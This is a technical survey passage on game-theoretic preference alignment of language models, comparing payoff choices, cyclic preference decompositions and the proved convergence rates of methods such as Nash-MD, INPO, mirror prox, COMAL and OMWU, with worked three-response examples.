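| **Preference game, τ = 0.1** | 97.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

RLHF treats the reward gap of 2 between the best and second-best responses the same as the gap of 2 between the second-best and the worst. In the game, the opponent nearly always gives the best response, and the other two usually lose to it. Win rate drops 38 points from the best response to the second-best, but only 11 more from the second-best to the worst. The worst response is therefore given about eight times as often as under RLHF.

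### Paying out log-odds instead

Under Bradley-Terry, the game becomes separable if its payoff is the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, instead of the win rate. The log-odds undo the logistic function and leave $r(y) - r(y')$. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) studies this as one case of a general game with payoff $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where Ψ can be any function. The identity function gives the usual preference game. The log-odds function gives the standard RLHF objective when Bradley-Terry holds, and a natural extension of that objective otherwise.

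How much does the choice of Ψ matter? Shi and colleagues answer this for games without a KL penalty, assuming that no two responses tie. They look at the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group. If one response beats all others, it is the whole Smith set. In the running example, the Smith set is A, B and C together. For any Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, they prove that the equilibrium always stays inside the Smith set exactly when two conditions hold:

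$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

The first condition keeps the game symmetric between the players, and the second makes losing worse than tying. Win rates and log-odds both satisfy them. Under either payoff, the equilibrium mixes several responses whenever no single response beats all the others. Switching the running example to log-odds changes the equilibrium only slightly, from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to about (0.403, 0.193, 0.403).

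Log-odds have no upper limit, so small errors in a preference model's most confident predictions become large errors in the payoff. For example, raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the win rate but 2.3 to the log-odds. Shi and colleagues note that in 2024 Azar and colleagues chose the identity function to avoid the overfitting they attributed to RLHF and DPO.

### Splitting any preference game in two

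Real preferences probably don't fit either payoff exactly, but any antisymmetric payoff can be split into a separable part and a remainder by averaging. Each response's reward is its mean payoff against all the others. The separable part is the difference between the two responses' rewards, and the remainder is the rest of the payoff.

In the running example, A earns 0, 0.2 and −0.1 against the three responses, so its mean is 1/30. B's mean is 0 and C's is −1/30. The rewards predict that A earns 1/30 against B, 2/30 against C, and that B earns 1/30 against C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual payoffs leaves

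$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & -0.1 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{30}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix is rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal amounts. Each row averages to zero, so no response is better than another overall.

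Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits this way, including games between neural networks with infinitely many possible players. They call the separable part transitive and the other part cyclic. Their proof extends combinatorial Hodge theory, which treats payoffs as flows between the points of a graph. The transitive part flows from high ratings to low ones, and the cyclic part circulates, with as much flowing into each point as out of it. Jiang and colleagues had applied Hodge theory to statistical ranking in 2011, and Balduzzi and colleagues also credit work by Candogan and colleagues from the same year.

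The name "cyclic" is somewhat misleading, because preferences that contain no cycle can still have a cyclic part. Suppose three responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, so that the payoffs are all ±1/2. The mean payoffs are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and subtracting the separable part leaves rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1/6. The running example has exactly the same remainder. The two games differ only in their separable parts. The separable part is ten times larger in the strict ranking, which is enough to determine the winner of every comparison.

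The split also depends on the weight each response gets in the average. If A and C each have weight 0.45 and B has 0.10, the rewards in the running example become −0.025 for A, 0 for B and 0.025 for C, which reverses the ranking. A fitted Bradley-Terry reward showed the same reversal when B was rare in the training data.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the split into a preference model that gives each response a scalar reward and a vector. The model predicts the log-odds that one response is preferred to another as the difference in their rewards plus a cyclic term computed from their vectors. The earlier General Preference Model used only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, with vectors of any fixed length, there are some cycles for which that model cannot represent another response that beats every response in the cycle. Adding a scalar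 reward solves this, because a response with a high enough reward beats them all.

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the hybrid improved on both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, for instance by 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it. This modest gain doesn't show how cyclic the preferences are. The fitted parts also match the mathematical ones only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues fix each vector's length at one and assume the vectors point evenly in all directions, which training doesn't guarantee.

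### How far a payoff is from additive

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, turn the size of the remainder into a convergence rate. They allow any bounded payoff, following Shi and colleagues, and define its distance from additivity as the largest error left by the best separable approximation:

$$\delta = \min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{y,\,y'}\;\big|\,u(y,y') - f(y) - g(y')\,\big|$$

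The paper sets the penalty strength to 1 and divides the payoff by τ instead, so its number is δ/τ. The maximum is over all pairs of responses the reference model can produce. Unlike the rewards in the split above, δ does not depend on how likely those responses are.

Finding the best $f$ and $g$ exactly means solving an enormous linear program, but for antisymmetric payoffs there is a simpler check. Take three responses and add the payoffs around the triangle, $u(y_1,y_2) + u(y_2,y_3) + u(y_3,y_1)$. A separable payoff always gives zero. Koriyama and Liang call the largest absolute value of this sum the triangle defect, Δ, and prove that

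$$\tfrac{1}{3}\Delta \;\leq\; \delta \;\leq\; \Delta$$

Additivity requires the three win rates around any triangle to sum to 1.5. In the running example they sum to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2, so Δ is 0.5 and δ is at least 1/6. The split above has no error larger than 1/6, so δ is exactly 1/6.

With Bradley-Terry preferences and log-odds payoffs, δ is zero. With win rates as payoffs, δ grows with the cube of the reward differences when they are small. For three responses, δ is about 0.005 if their rewards are spaced 1/2 apart and about 0.09 if they are spaced 2 apart. If $N$ responses are strictly ranked and the better one always wins, the definition gives $\delta = (N-2)/(2N)$. For 20 responses that is 0.45, close to 1/2, the largest value possible for win-rate payoffs. A perfectly transitive ranking can therefore have nearly the maximum δ, even though Koriyama and Liang describe δ as capturing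 the non-transitive structure of preferences. A large δ may only mean that the payoffs should have been log-odds instead of win rates.

### Rates that adapt to the distance

The KL charge for leaving the current policy, $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$, is what Koriyama and Liang call local regularisation. They ask what happens without it. Each update then goes straight to the best regularised reply to the current policy:

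$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi_t)/\tau\big)$$

They prove that this update brings the policy closer to the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least δ/τ each time:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi^*_\tau) \;\leq\; \frac{\delta}{\tau}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_t, \pi^*_\tau)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. If δ/τ is below 1, the last iterate converges geometrically. The paper's theorem counts one update for each player as a single iteration, so its convergence factor per iteration is $(\delta/\tau)^2$.

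The proof subtracts the best separable approximation from the payoff, which leaves a remainder that is never larger than δ. The opponent's term $g$ is the same for all responses and cancels, while $f$ reweights the reference model in the same way in every round, so the reply depends on the opponent's policy only through the remainder. When that policy changes, the exponents in the reply change by at most δ/τ times the total change in the opponent's probabilities. Turning exponents into probabilities can't amplify that change, so whenever δ/τ is below 1, the replies to two different opponents are closer together than the opponents were. When δ is zero, the first update reaches the equilibrium.

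In the running example, the theorem applies when τ is above 1/6. At τ = 0.2, the distance falls by at least 17% per update. At τ = 0.1, the theorem no longer applies, but the policy still converges, with the distance shrinking by about 7% per update near equilibrium. Below about τ = 0.093, the policy no longer converges. At τ = 0.05, the updates cycle: starting from the uniform policy, the second update puts 67% on A, the third puts 77% on C, and the fourth puts 88% on B.

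A τ of 1/6 is a strong penalty here. The equilibrium is about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which keeps B close to its one-third share in the reference model, whereas without regularisation B would get only 0.2. Since win-rate payoffs never exceed 1/2, any τ above 1/2 satisfies the condition for every set of preferences. With a τ of 0.01, the condition holds only if the win rates around every triangle sum to within 0.03 of 1.5.

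Local regularisation removes the restriction on τ. In this version, the opponent first moves to its best regularised reply, and the policy then improves against that reply while paying the charge for leaving its current position. In the units used here, Koriyama and Liang prove that any step size η up to $\tau/\delta^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\leq\; (1 + \eta\tau)^{-t}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \mu)$$

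At the largest allowed step, the divisor per round is $1 + \tau^2/\delta^2$. Earlier guarantees of this kind depended on the largest payoff instead of δ. For the three strictly ranked responses, the largest payoff is 1/2 and δ is 1/6. With τ = 0.05, cutting the divergence by a factor of 100 takes 54 rounds by this formula, but 463 if 1/2 replaces δ.

One has to know δ in advance to choose the step size that gives the faster rate. Each round also requires sampling from a geometric mixture of the reference model and the current policy, in which each response's probability is a weighted product of its probabilities under the two. Koriyama and Liang acknowledge that this is hard in practice, and believe some local regularisation is necessary for general payoffs. Without local regularisation, the update adapts to δ automatically, but only when δ/τ is below 1.

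### A Markov chain over answers

The method that Koriyama and Liang actually propose is not a game. Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF) starts from an answer $y$ and draws a new answer $y'$ with probability

$$K(y \to y') \propto \mu(y')\,\exp\!\big(u(y',y)/\tau\big)$$

This favours answers that people prefer to the current one, while staying close to what the reference model would write. The next step does the same from the new answer. In MCHF, the reply can therefore depend on the specific previous answer, whereas in the game a single new policy has to reply to the opponent's whole distribution of answers.

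Repeating the step leads to a stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. Koriyama and Liang prove that the total variation distance from it shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

$$c = \min\!\big(1 - e^{-2\delta/\tau},\; \delta/\tau\big)$$

This is always below 1, so the chain converges for any bounded payoff and any τ, with no step size to choose. It converges even at τ = 0.05, where the game's update without local regularisation cycles.

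The chain usually settles on a distribution that is not an equilibrium. In the running example with τ = 0.1, it converges to about (0.381, 0.310, 0.309), while the regularised equilibrium is (0.427, 0.267, 0.306). The equilibrium's limit on how often a rival can win does not apply to the chain's distribution.

As δ/τ shrinks, the two methods agree more closely, and both approach the RLHF policy whose reward is each response's mean payoff against the reference model. Koriyama and Liang find that the first correction to that policy, which comes from the remainder, is also the same for both methods. When the game starts from the reference model, the first update gives exactly this RLHF policy, and the second includes the correction to first order. Koriyama and Liang therefore suggest that two rounds may capture most of the benefit of iterating when δ/τ is small. Two rounds are not enough when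 δ/τ is larger. In the running example at τ = 0.05, the second update gives B a probability of 5%, while the equilibrium gives it about 23%.

The chain can also refine answers while someone is using the model. Koriyama and Liang illustrate this with three people whose rankings of three answers form a cycle, which produces the same one-sixth rock-paper-scissors payoffs as above. The equilibrium is uniform, so someone who keeps resampling needs three answers on average to get their favourite. If the chain always moves to the answer most preferred to the current one, the average is two. But never repeating an answer also brings the average down to two, so the example doesn't show much benefit from using the preferences.

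### What the rates assume, and what δ is in practice

These theorems assume that payoffs and updates are exact and that a policy can be any distribution over the reference model's possible answers. They also depend on the worst pair of answers. A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so one odd triangle of very improbable answers can make δ large even if the model would never write them. A rate that gave less weight to improbable answers would be more useful, but the proof has to bound the remainder for every pair.

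Koriyama and Liang don't measure δ on real preference data. Their numerical test uses 20 artificial responses, with random rewards and a smaller random disturbance added to each comparison. In this test, the equilibrium and the chain's distribution nearly coincide, and the first-order correction accurately predicts how both differ from RLHF. But the simulation assumes that rewards are the main influence on preferences, so it can't show whether this is true of people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found intransitive choices in human preference data. This suggests that δ isn't zero even for log-odds payoffs, but it doesn't show how large δ is.

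The triangle defect of any three answers gives a lower bound on δ, but no number of sampled triangles gives an upper bound. People's judgements are also noisy. With 100 independent judgements per pair, the sum of three win rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.09, three times the 0.03 that matters when τ is 0.01. Picking the largest defect from many triangles would exaggerate the noise further. A learned preference model is easier to test because it gives exact probabilities for any number of triangles, but the result would include the model's own errors as well as people's inconsistencies.

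## How can the final model reach equilibrium when preferences are cyclic?

There are two ways to stop the spiral. One changes the game by adding the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a single equilibrium. The other keeps the original game but changes the update to respond to the opponent's predicted next policy as well as its current one.

### Why the penalty stops the cycling

When both players of the regularised game use the policy π, the gradient of a player's payoff gives each response the score

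$$F_\pi(y) = P(y \succ \pi) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Self-play makes responses with above-average scores more likely. For any two policies, these scores satisfy

$$\sum_y \big(\pi(y)-\pi'(y)\big)\big(F_\pi(y)-F_{\pi'}(y)\big) = -\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\big]$$

Antisymmetry makes the total contribution of the win rates zero. This leaves only the penalty, whose contribution is negative whenever the policies differ. A game with this property is called strongly monotone. If training took infinitely small steps, the distance $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)$ to the regularised equilibrium would shrink at a relative rate of at least τ. With τ = 0, the distance to a full mixture like the one in the running example would stay constant, and the policy would circle forever.

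Each step of size $\eta$ pushes the policy away from equilibrium by an amount that grows with $\eta^2$, while the penalty, with strength $\tau$, pulls it back by an amount that grows with $\eta\tau$. The policy therefore converges if $\eta$ is small enough relative to $\tau$.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies mirror descent to the regularised game:

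$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\mu(y) + \eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t) + c$$

Here $c$ is the normalising constant. The only change from multiplicative weights is that each update also moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way back to the reference model's. *COMAL* proves that when $\eta \leq \tau/(\tau^2+\tfrac12)$, every update multiplies the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\tau/2$, so convergence is linear.

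For τ = 0.1, the largest step size the theorem allows is about 0.196, which guarantees a reduction of 1% per update. Much larger steps work in the running example. Near the equilibrium, the update converges for step sizes up to about 10, and with η = 5 the error falls by almost a third per update. But when the penalty is small, convergence is slow even with the best step size, which reduces the error by only about 0.6% per update for τ = 0.01.

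Language model training uses much larger steps than the theorem allows. The main runs in *COMAL* set the step size η to 500 and ητ to 1/3, so τ is about 0.00067. For that τ, the theorem covers step sizes only up to about 0.0013.

INPO also has a practical advantage over methods that estimate win rates. It draws two responses from the current policy, asks which one the preference model prefers, and minimises

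$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\mu(y_w)}{\mu(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. A single comparison says little about either response's win rate, but the errors average out. Over many pairs, this loss has the same minimiser as one that uses the exact difference in win rates. The result requires both responses to be independent samples from the current policy. In the language model runs, the training pairs are instead the best and worst of five samples, so the result no longer applies exactly.

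### Playing against a policy closer to the reference

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced with the game itself, differs from INPO in its opponent. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

It then improves against this mixture, starting from it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)\big)$$

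INPO starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against $\pi_t$. Munos and colleagues prove that for Nash-MD

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \leq (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

With a fixed step size, the last term prevents the bound from reaching zero. They therefore shrink the step size as training goes on, setting it to $2/(\tau(t+2))$ at update $t$, which gives

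$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \leq \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

The bound doesn't depend on how many responses exist or how improbable the reference model makes them.

Nash-MD needs shrinking steps to converge to the regularised equilibrium. With a fixed step size, it would usually move away from the equilibrium even if it started there, because its opponent would be the mixture rather than the equilibrium policy. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and η = 5, Nash-MD settles near (0.455, 0.278, 0.267), whereas the equilibrium is (0.427, 0.267, 0.306).

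Sampling from the mixture is also hard for a language model, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible texts. Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation instead. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* points out that nobody has shown whether the guarantee still holds under this approximation.

### Looking one step ahead

The spiral arises because each update responds to an opponent that is about to move. Mirror prox corrects for this with a trial step. It computes where the policy would go next, measures win rates against that trial policy, and then makes the real update from the original position:

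$$\pi_{t+1/2} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$$

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi_{t+1/2}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$$

The trial step stops the spiral even without a penalty. In the running example with τ = 0 and η = 10, plain multiplicative weights moves from the uniform policy to (0.448, 0.321, 0.230), and the KL distance from equilibrium rises from 0.044 to 0.080. Mirror prox uses this point only as its trial policy. Against a policy that often answers A, B does badly and C does better than before. The real update, which also starts from the uniform policy, therefore moves to (0.507, 0.217, 0.276), and the distance falls from 0.044 to 0.037.

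Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) proposed this method for preference games in the first version of the paper now titled *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and called it Nash Mirror Prox (Nash-MP). Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) uses the same two-step update, with the step size expressed differently.

By the standard mirror-prox argument, each round divides the KL distance by at least $1+\eta\tau$ for any step size η up to 2. Plain mirror descent needs smaller steps as τ shrinks, but mirror prox doesn't, so the number of rounds mirror prox needs grows as 1/τ instead of 1/τ². When payoffs are nearly separable, Koriyama and Liang's bound can allow even larger steps.

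The difference is large even in the running example. Suppose τ is 0.1, training starts from the uniform policy, and the target is a KL distance of 0.0001 from the regularised equilibrium. In the worst case, Nash-MD is guaranteed to reach the target within 8 million updates, mirror descent within 540, and mirror prox within 60 (30 rounds of two updates each). All three methods may reach it sooner.

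Each round of mirror prox takes two rounds of sampling and two of training. EGPO makes one gradient update per step instead of solving each step as a separate training problem. However, to match the theoretical update exactly, it has to compute that gradient from responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones. This is impractical for text, as Tiapkin and colleagues object, because nearly every uniformly random text is meaningless.

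### When the policy is a neural network

The proofs of these rates all assume that the policy is a table with a separate probability for each response. A network's policy depends on its weights, and the payoff isn't concave in those weights, so none of the proofs apply directly.

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse gradient updates to the weights. They start with plain self-play, in which the model samples two responses and adjusts its weights to favour the preferred one, with a penalty for leaving the reference model. They prove that the last iterate converges at a linear rate with exact gradients if the penalty's strength, τ, is large enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with the weights. They don't know whether this condition is necessary for convergence or only for their proof. In their experiments with a small penalty, performance did not improve steadily, which suggests the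 condition may reflect a real instability.

Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model. An outer loop fixes the copy, solves the resulting game approximately and then replaces the copy with the solution. Plain self-play is stable in this inner game because the total penalty is stronger. The second penalty doesn't change the final solution, because it vanishes once the policy and its copy agree. This is the proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s. They prove that the last iterate comes within ε of the best possible regularised payoff after about 1/ε updates for a single prompt and about 1/ε² across many prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

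These results still assume that the network's gradients are small only when the policy is near equilibrium, apart from an error term that reflects what the network can't represent. The assumption holds for a table of probabilities and some other well-behaved policies, but nobody has verified it for a large language model. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the occasional copying with a moving average of the model's weights.

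### What the penalty costs

The bias of the regularised equilibrium is easy to check in the running example. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the original payoffs against (0.427, 0.267, 0.306) are:

- A earns $0.2(0.267) - 0.1(0.306) = 0.023$.
- B earns $-0.2(0.427) + 0.2(0.306) = -0.024$.
- C earns $0.1(0.427) - 0.2(0.267) = -0.011$.

Dividing these payoffs by 0.1 and exponentiating gives weights of about 1.256, 0.785 and 0.899. Normalising these weights gives 0.427, 0.267 and 0.306 again, so these probabilities are the equilibrium of the regularised game. A's payoff of 0.023 corresponds to its 52.3% win rate.

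The duality gap in the original game is therefore 0.046. The uniform reference model has a gap of 0.067, so solving the regularised game exactly removes only about a third of the gap. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium is about (0.413, 0.201, 0.386), and always answering A wins only 50.2% of the time against it.

A rival language model's advantage is at most τ times its KL divergence from the reference model, so rivals that can move further from the reference may gain a larger advantage. The earlier rival that always gives one particular 100-token answer has a divergence of about 69. With τ = 0.00067, it could win at most 54.6% of the time, but with τ = 0.01 the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A small τ keeps the bias low but also makes the guaranteed convergence slow.

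### Resetting the reference model

COMAL removes the bias by repeating the regularised game. It solves the game around the current reference model, makes the solution the new reference model and starts again. Let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the regularised equilibrium around μ, and let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game. Putting the fixed-point equation into the definition of KL divergence gives

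$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\|\mu) + \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(P(\pi^*\succ\pi_{\text{new}}) - \tfrac12\Big)$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative because $\pi^*$ never loses on average. For any τ, every reset therefore brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium, unless the policy is already there.

In the running example with τ = 0.1, the first solution is the biased equilibrium above. Its KL distance from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is 0.023, down from 0.044. Solving the game again around that policy gives about (0.467, 0.205, 0.328), which reduces the distance to about 0.012. No rival beats this new policy more than about 50.8% of the time.

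Resetting the reference model too often brings the spiral back. The first update in each regularised game starts at the reference model, where the penalty has no effect, so it is an ordinary multiplicative weights update. Resetting after every update would therefore be the same as running multiplicative weights without the penalty.

*COMAL* proves that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if each regularised game is solved only approximately. But the proof gives no convergence rate and requires very high accuracy. For the running example, starting from the uniform policy, the permitted error at the first reset is about $4\times10^{-26}$. Mirror descent would need about 5,500 updates to guarantee this, and the tolerance gets tighter with every reset. These constants are probably much stricter than necessary, but no theorem covers the handful of inner updates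 that are practical in a language model run.

Wang and colleagues independently developed Magnetic Preference Optimization (Magnetic PO), which also keeps moving the reference policy. According to *COMAL*, Magnetic PO's proof requires an exact solution to every regularised game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists it in a comparison as reaching a gap of ε in about 1/ε² steps, again ignoring logarithms.

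EGPO is simpler and solves only one regularised game, with a very small τ. The bias is proportional to τ, so reaching a target gap of ε requires τ proportional to ε. The number of rounds grows as 1/τ, so EGPO needs about 1/ε rounds. Plain mirror descent with the same penalty needs about 1/ε² rounds, because its round count grows as 1/τ².

### Using the last round as a forecast

Optimistic methods work on the original game and avoid mirror prox's extra round of sampling. They assume that the opponent's next policy will resemble its last one, and they use the previous round's win rates for the trial step:

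$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi_{t-1}) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi'_t)$$

$$\pi'_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi'_t)$$

The second line is the actual update, and $\pi'_t$ is an auxiliary policy that the method must store. Zhang and colleagues call their version Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). It needs only one set of sampled responses per round but trains two models on them. An equivalent form makes a single update using twice the current win rates minus the previous ones.

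Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy's gap shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T. With η = 1/2, the usual regret argument bounds the gap by $4\log N/T$ when there are $N$ possible responses. For 100-token answers and a gap of 0.01, the faster rate reduces the number of updates needed from 22 million to about 430,000. Their theorem as printed has $\sqrt{\log N}$ instead of $\log N$. That can't be right when $N$ is large, because even if one response always beats all the others, its odds grow by a factor of only $e^{1/4}$ per update, so it takes about $4\log N$ updates to reach a probability of one half.

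The ONPO paper cites an earlier result by Wei and colleagues, which gives the last iterate a linear convergence rate if the equilibrium is unique. Chen and colleagues instead assume that some equilibrium has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. They call their method Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU), but its update is the same as ONPO's. After a burn-in period, during which the policy may still oscillate, the KL distance to the equilibrium shrinks at a linear rate.

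Both the burn-in and the rate depend on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, $p_{\min}$. Wei and colleagues' bound depends exponentially on $1/p_{\min}$, while Chen and colleagues give a polynomial dependence. Their burn-in bound grows as $1/p_{\min}^6$, although they believe it isn't tight.

The burn-in is long because a response may become very rare before it has to recover. Suppose the policy has settled into a near-equilibrium among some responses, and another response with probability $10^{-30}$ beats that mixture by 0.1. Its log-probability rises by about 0.1η per update, so it needs about 690/η updates to become common. For most of this time, the response would not appear among the answers sampled to train a language model.

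### Making the average policy the last one

In 2025 Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo and colleagues published a reduction that makes these special updates unnecessary in principle. It works for general two-player games, not just preference games. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm in the background but plays the average of all the policies the algorithm has produced so far. The latest policy played is then the average iterate, so any guarantee for the average becomes a guarantee for the last iterate. Applied to OMWU, the reduction gives a gap of order $\log N/T$ without requiring uniqueness or full support.

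The background algorithm needs payoffs against the opponent's hidden policy $\pi_t$, but the players only see payoffs against its average $\bar\pi_t$. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the players can recover the missing ones:

$$u(y,\pi_t) = t\,u(y,\bar\pi_t) - (t-1)\,u(y,\bar\pi_{t-1})$$

When win rates are estimated, this multiplies the noise by roughly $t$. In language model self-play, however, one developer controls both players and can measure win rates against $\pi_t$ directly.

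The average policy is harder to produce. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their probabilities over texts, so developers would have to keep every past model or train a new one to imitate the mixture. Imitation would add error that the theorem doesn't cover. With about three training iterations, keeping the models is feasible, and Zhang and colleagues note that the mixture could then be deployed directly. They still output the last policy, and the theorem guarantees nothing meaningful about the average after so few iterations.

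The table collects the proved rates. A target gap is written ε, and "about" ignores logarithms and constants.

| Method | Game solved | Iterate covered | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | Gap at most $\sqrt{2\log N/T}$ |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ |
| INPO | Regularised | Last | KL times $1-\eta\tau/2$ per update |
| Nash-MP, EGPO | Regularised | Last | KL divided by $1+\eta\tau$ per two updates |
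| Proximal self-play on network weights | Regularised | Last | About 1/ε updates for one prompt, 1/ε² for many |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Converges if an equilibrium has full support, with no rate |
| Magnetic PO | Original | Last | About 1/ε² steps |
| EGPO with small τ | Original | Last | About 1/ε rounds |
| ONPO, OMWU | Original | Average | Gap proportional to $1/T$ |
| ONPO, OMWU | Original | Last | Linear if the equilibrium is unique, or after a burn-in if one has full support |
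| Playing the average of OMWU | Original | Last | Gap of order $\log N/T$ |

Munos and colleagues prove the 1/T rate above for Nash-MD, but other papers describe its convergence inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call the rate linear. A comparison table in *COMAL* marks the method as not converging, although the paper's text says that it converges in the regularised game.

### Is full support plausible for text?

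A response can appear in an equilibrium only if it wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium mixture. If it won less often, moving its probability to other responses would improve the policy. An equilibrium with full support, which gives every possible response some probability, therefore requires all of them to meet this condition. For a language model, they include random characters, answers in the wrong language and answers to a different question. If people prefer a sensible mixture of answers to even one of these, no equilibrium has full support.

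The condition is hard to meet even when none of the responses are nonsense. If each pair of responses gets a random payoff that is equally likely to favour either one, a full-support equilibrium almost never exists for an even number of responses. For an odd number $N$, it exists with probability $2^{-(N-1)}$, which is 1/4 for three responses and about one in a thousand for eleven.

COMAL depends on the same condition, since its convergence theorem assumes an equilibrium that uses every response the initial policy can produce. *COMAL* calls this assumption mild because it is weaker than the bounded probability ratios assumed in earlier work. But a language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so the equilibrium would have to use nearly all of them, including nonsense. Blocking improbable tokens during sampling would remove most of the nonsense, but every remaining answer would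 still have to tie against the equilibrium policy.

The alternative condition, a unique equilibrium, also fails, because many texts differ only in ways that no reader would notice or care about, such as an extra space. If people treat two such answers identically in every comparison, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change any win rate, so if an equilibrium gives either one positive probability, there are infinitely many equilibria.

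Even if every text did tie, the bound would be too large to be useful. With $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers, the smallest equilibrium probability is at most $10^{-469}$, and raising its inverse to the sixth power gives a burn-in factor above $10^{2800}$.

Without full support, the theorems don't apply, but the methods may still converge. For example, if one response beats all the others, even plain multiplicative weights converges to it. EGPO's 1/ε rate needs neither condition, so it is a better basis for a claim about text, provided its updates can be carried out accurately.

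### Experiments on small games

Researchers can compute the duality gap exactly in matrix games. The experiments in *COMAL* use three responses with a strong cycle, in which $b$ beats $a$ 90% of the time, $c$ beats $b$ 90% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 80% of the time. The equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Every method starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Most use η = 0.3, and those with a penalty use τ = 0.1.

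Mirror descent, SPPO and repeated rounds of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) all moved in widening cycles. An exact IPO round is a mirror descent step. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost every time. INPO converged to a point that is not the original game's equilibrium. Solving its fixed-point equation gives a point near (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), with a gap of about 0.06. COMAL reset its reference policy every 25 updates, and its gap fell to the order of $10^{-11}$ over 5,000 updates, even with far fewer inner updates than its theorem requires.

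Chen and colleagues generated larger random games, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones. They compared OMWU with mirror descent, SPPO, Magnetic PO, ONPO and EGPO, setting the penalty to 0.001 for the regularised methods. In the tabular games, OMWU's gap shrank at a linear rate, while the regularised methods stalled at a level set by the penalty. OMWU also did best with neural policies, though less clearly.

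The construction of the games favours OMWU. It starts from randomly drawn policies and sets the payoffs so that each policy is an equilibrium, which guarantees an equilibrium with full support whenever at least one policy is drawn. The experiments therefore confirm the theorem where its assumption holds, but they don't test cases where the assumption fails.

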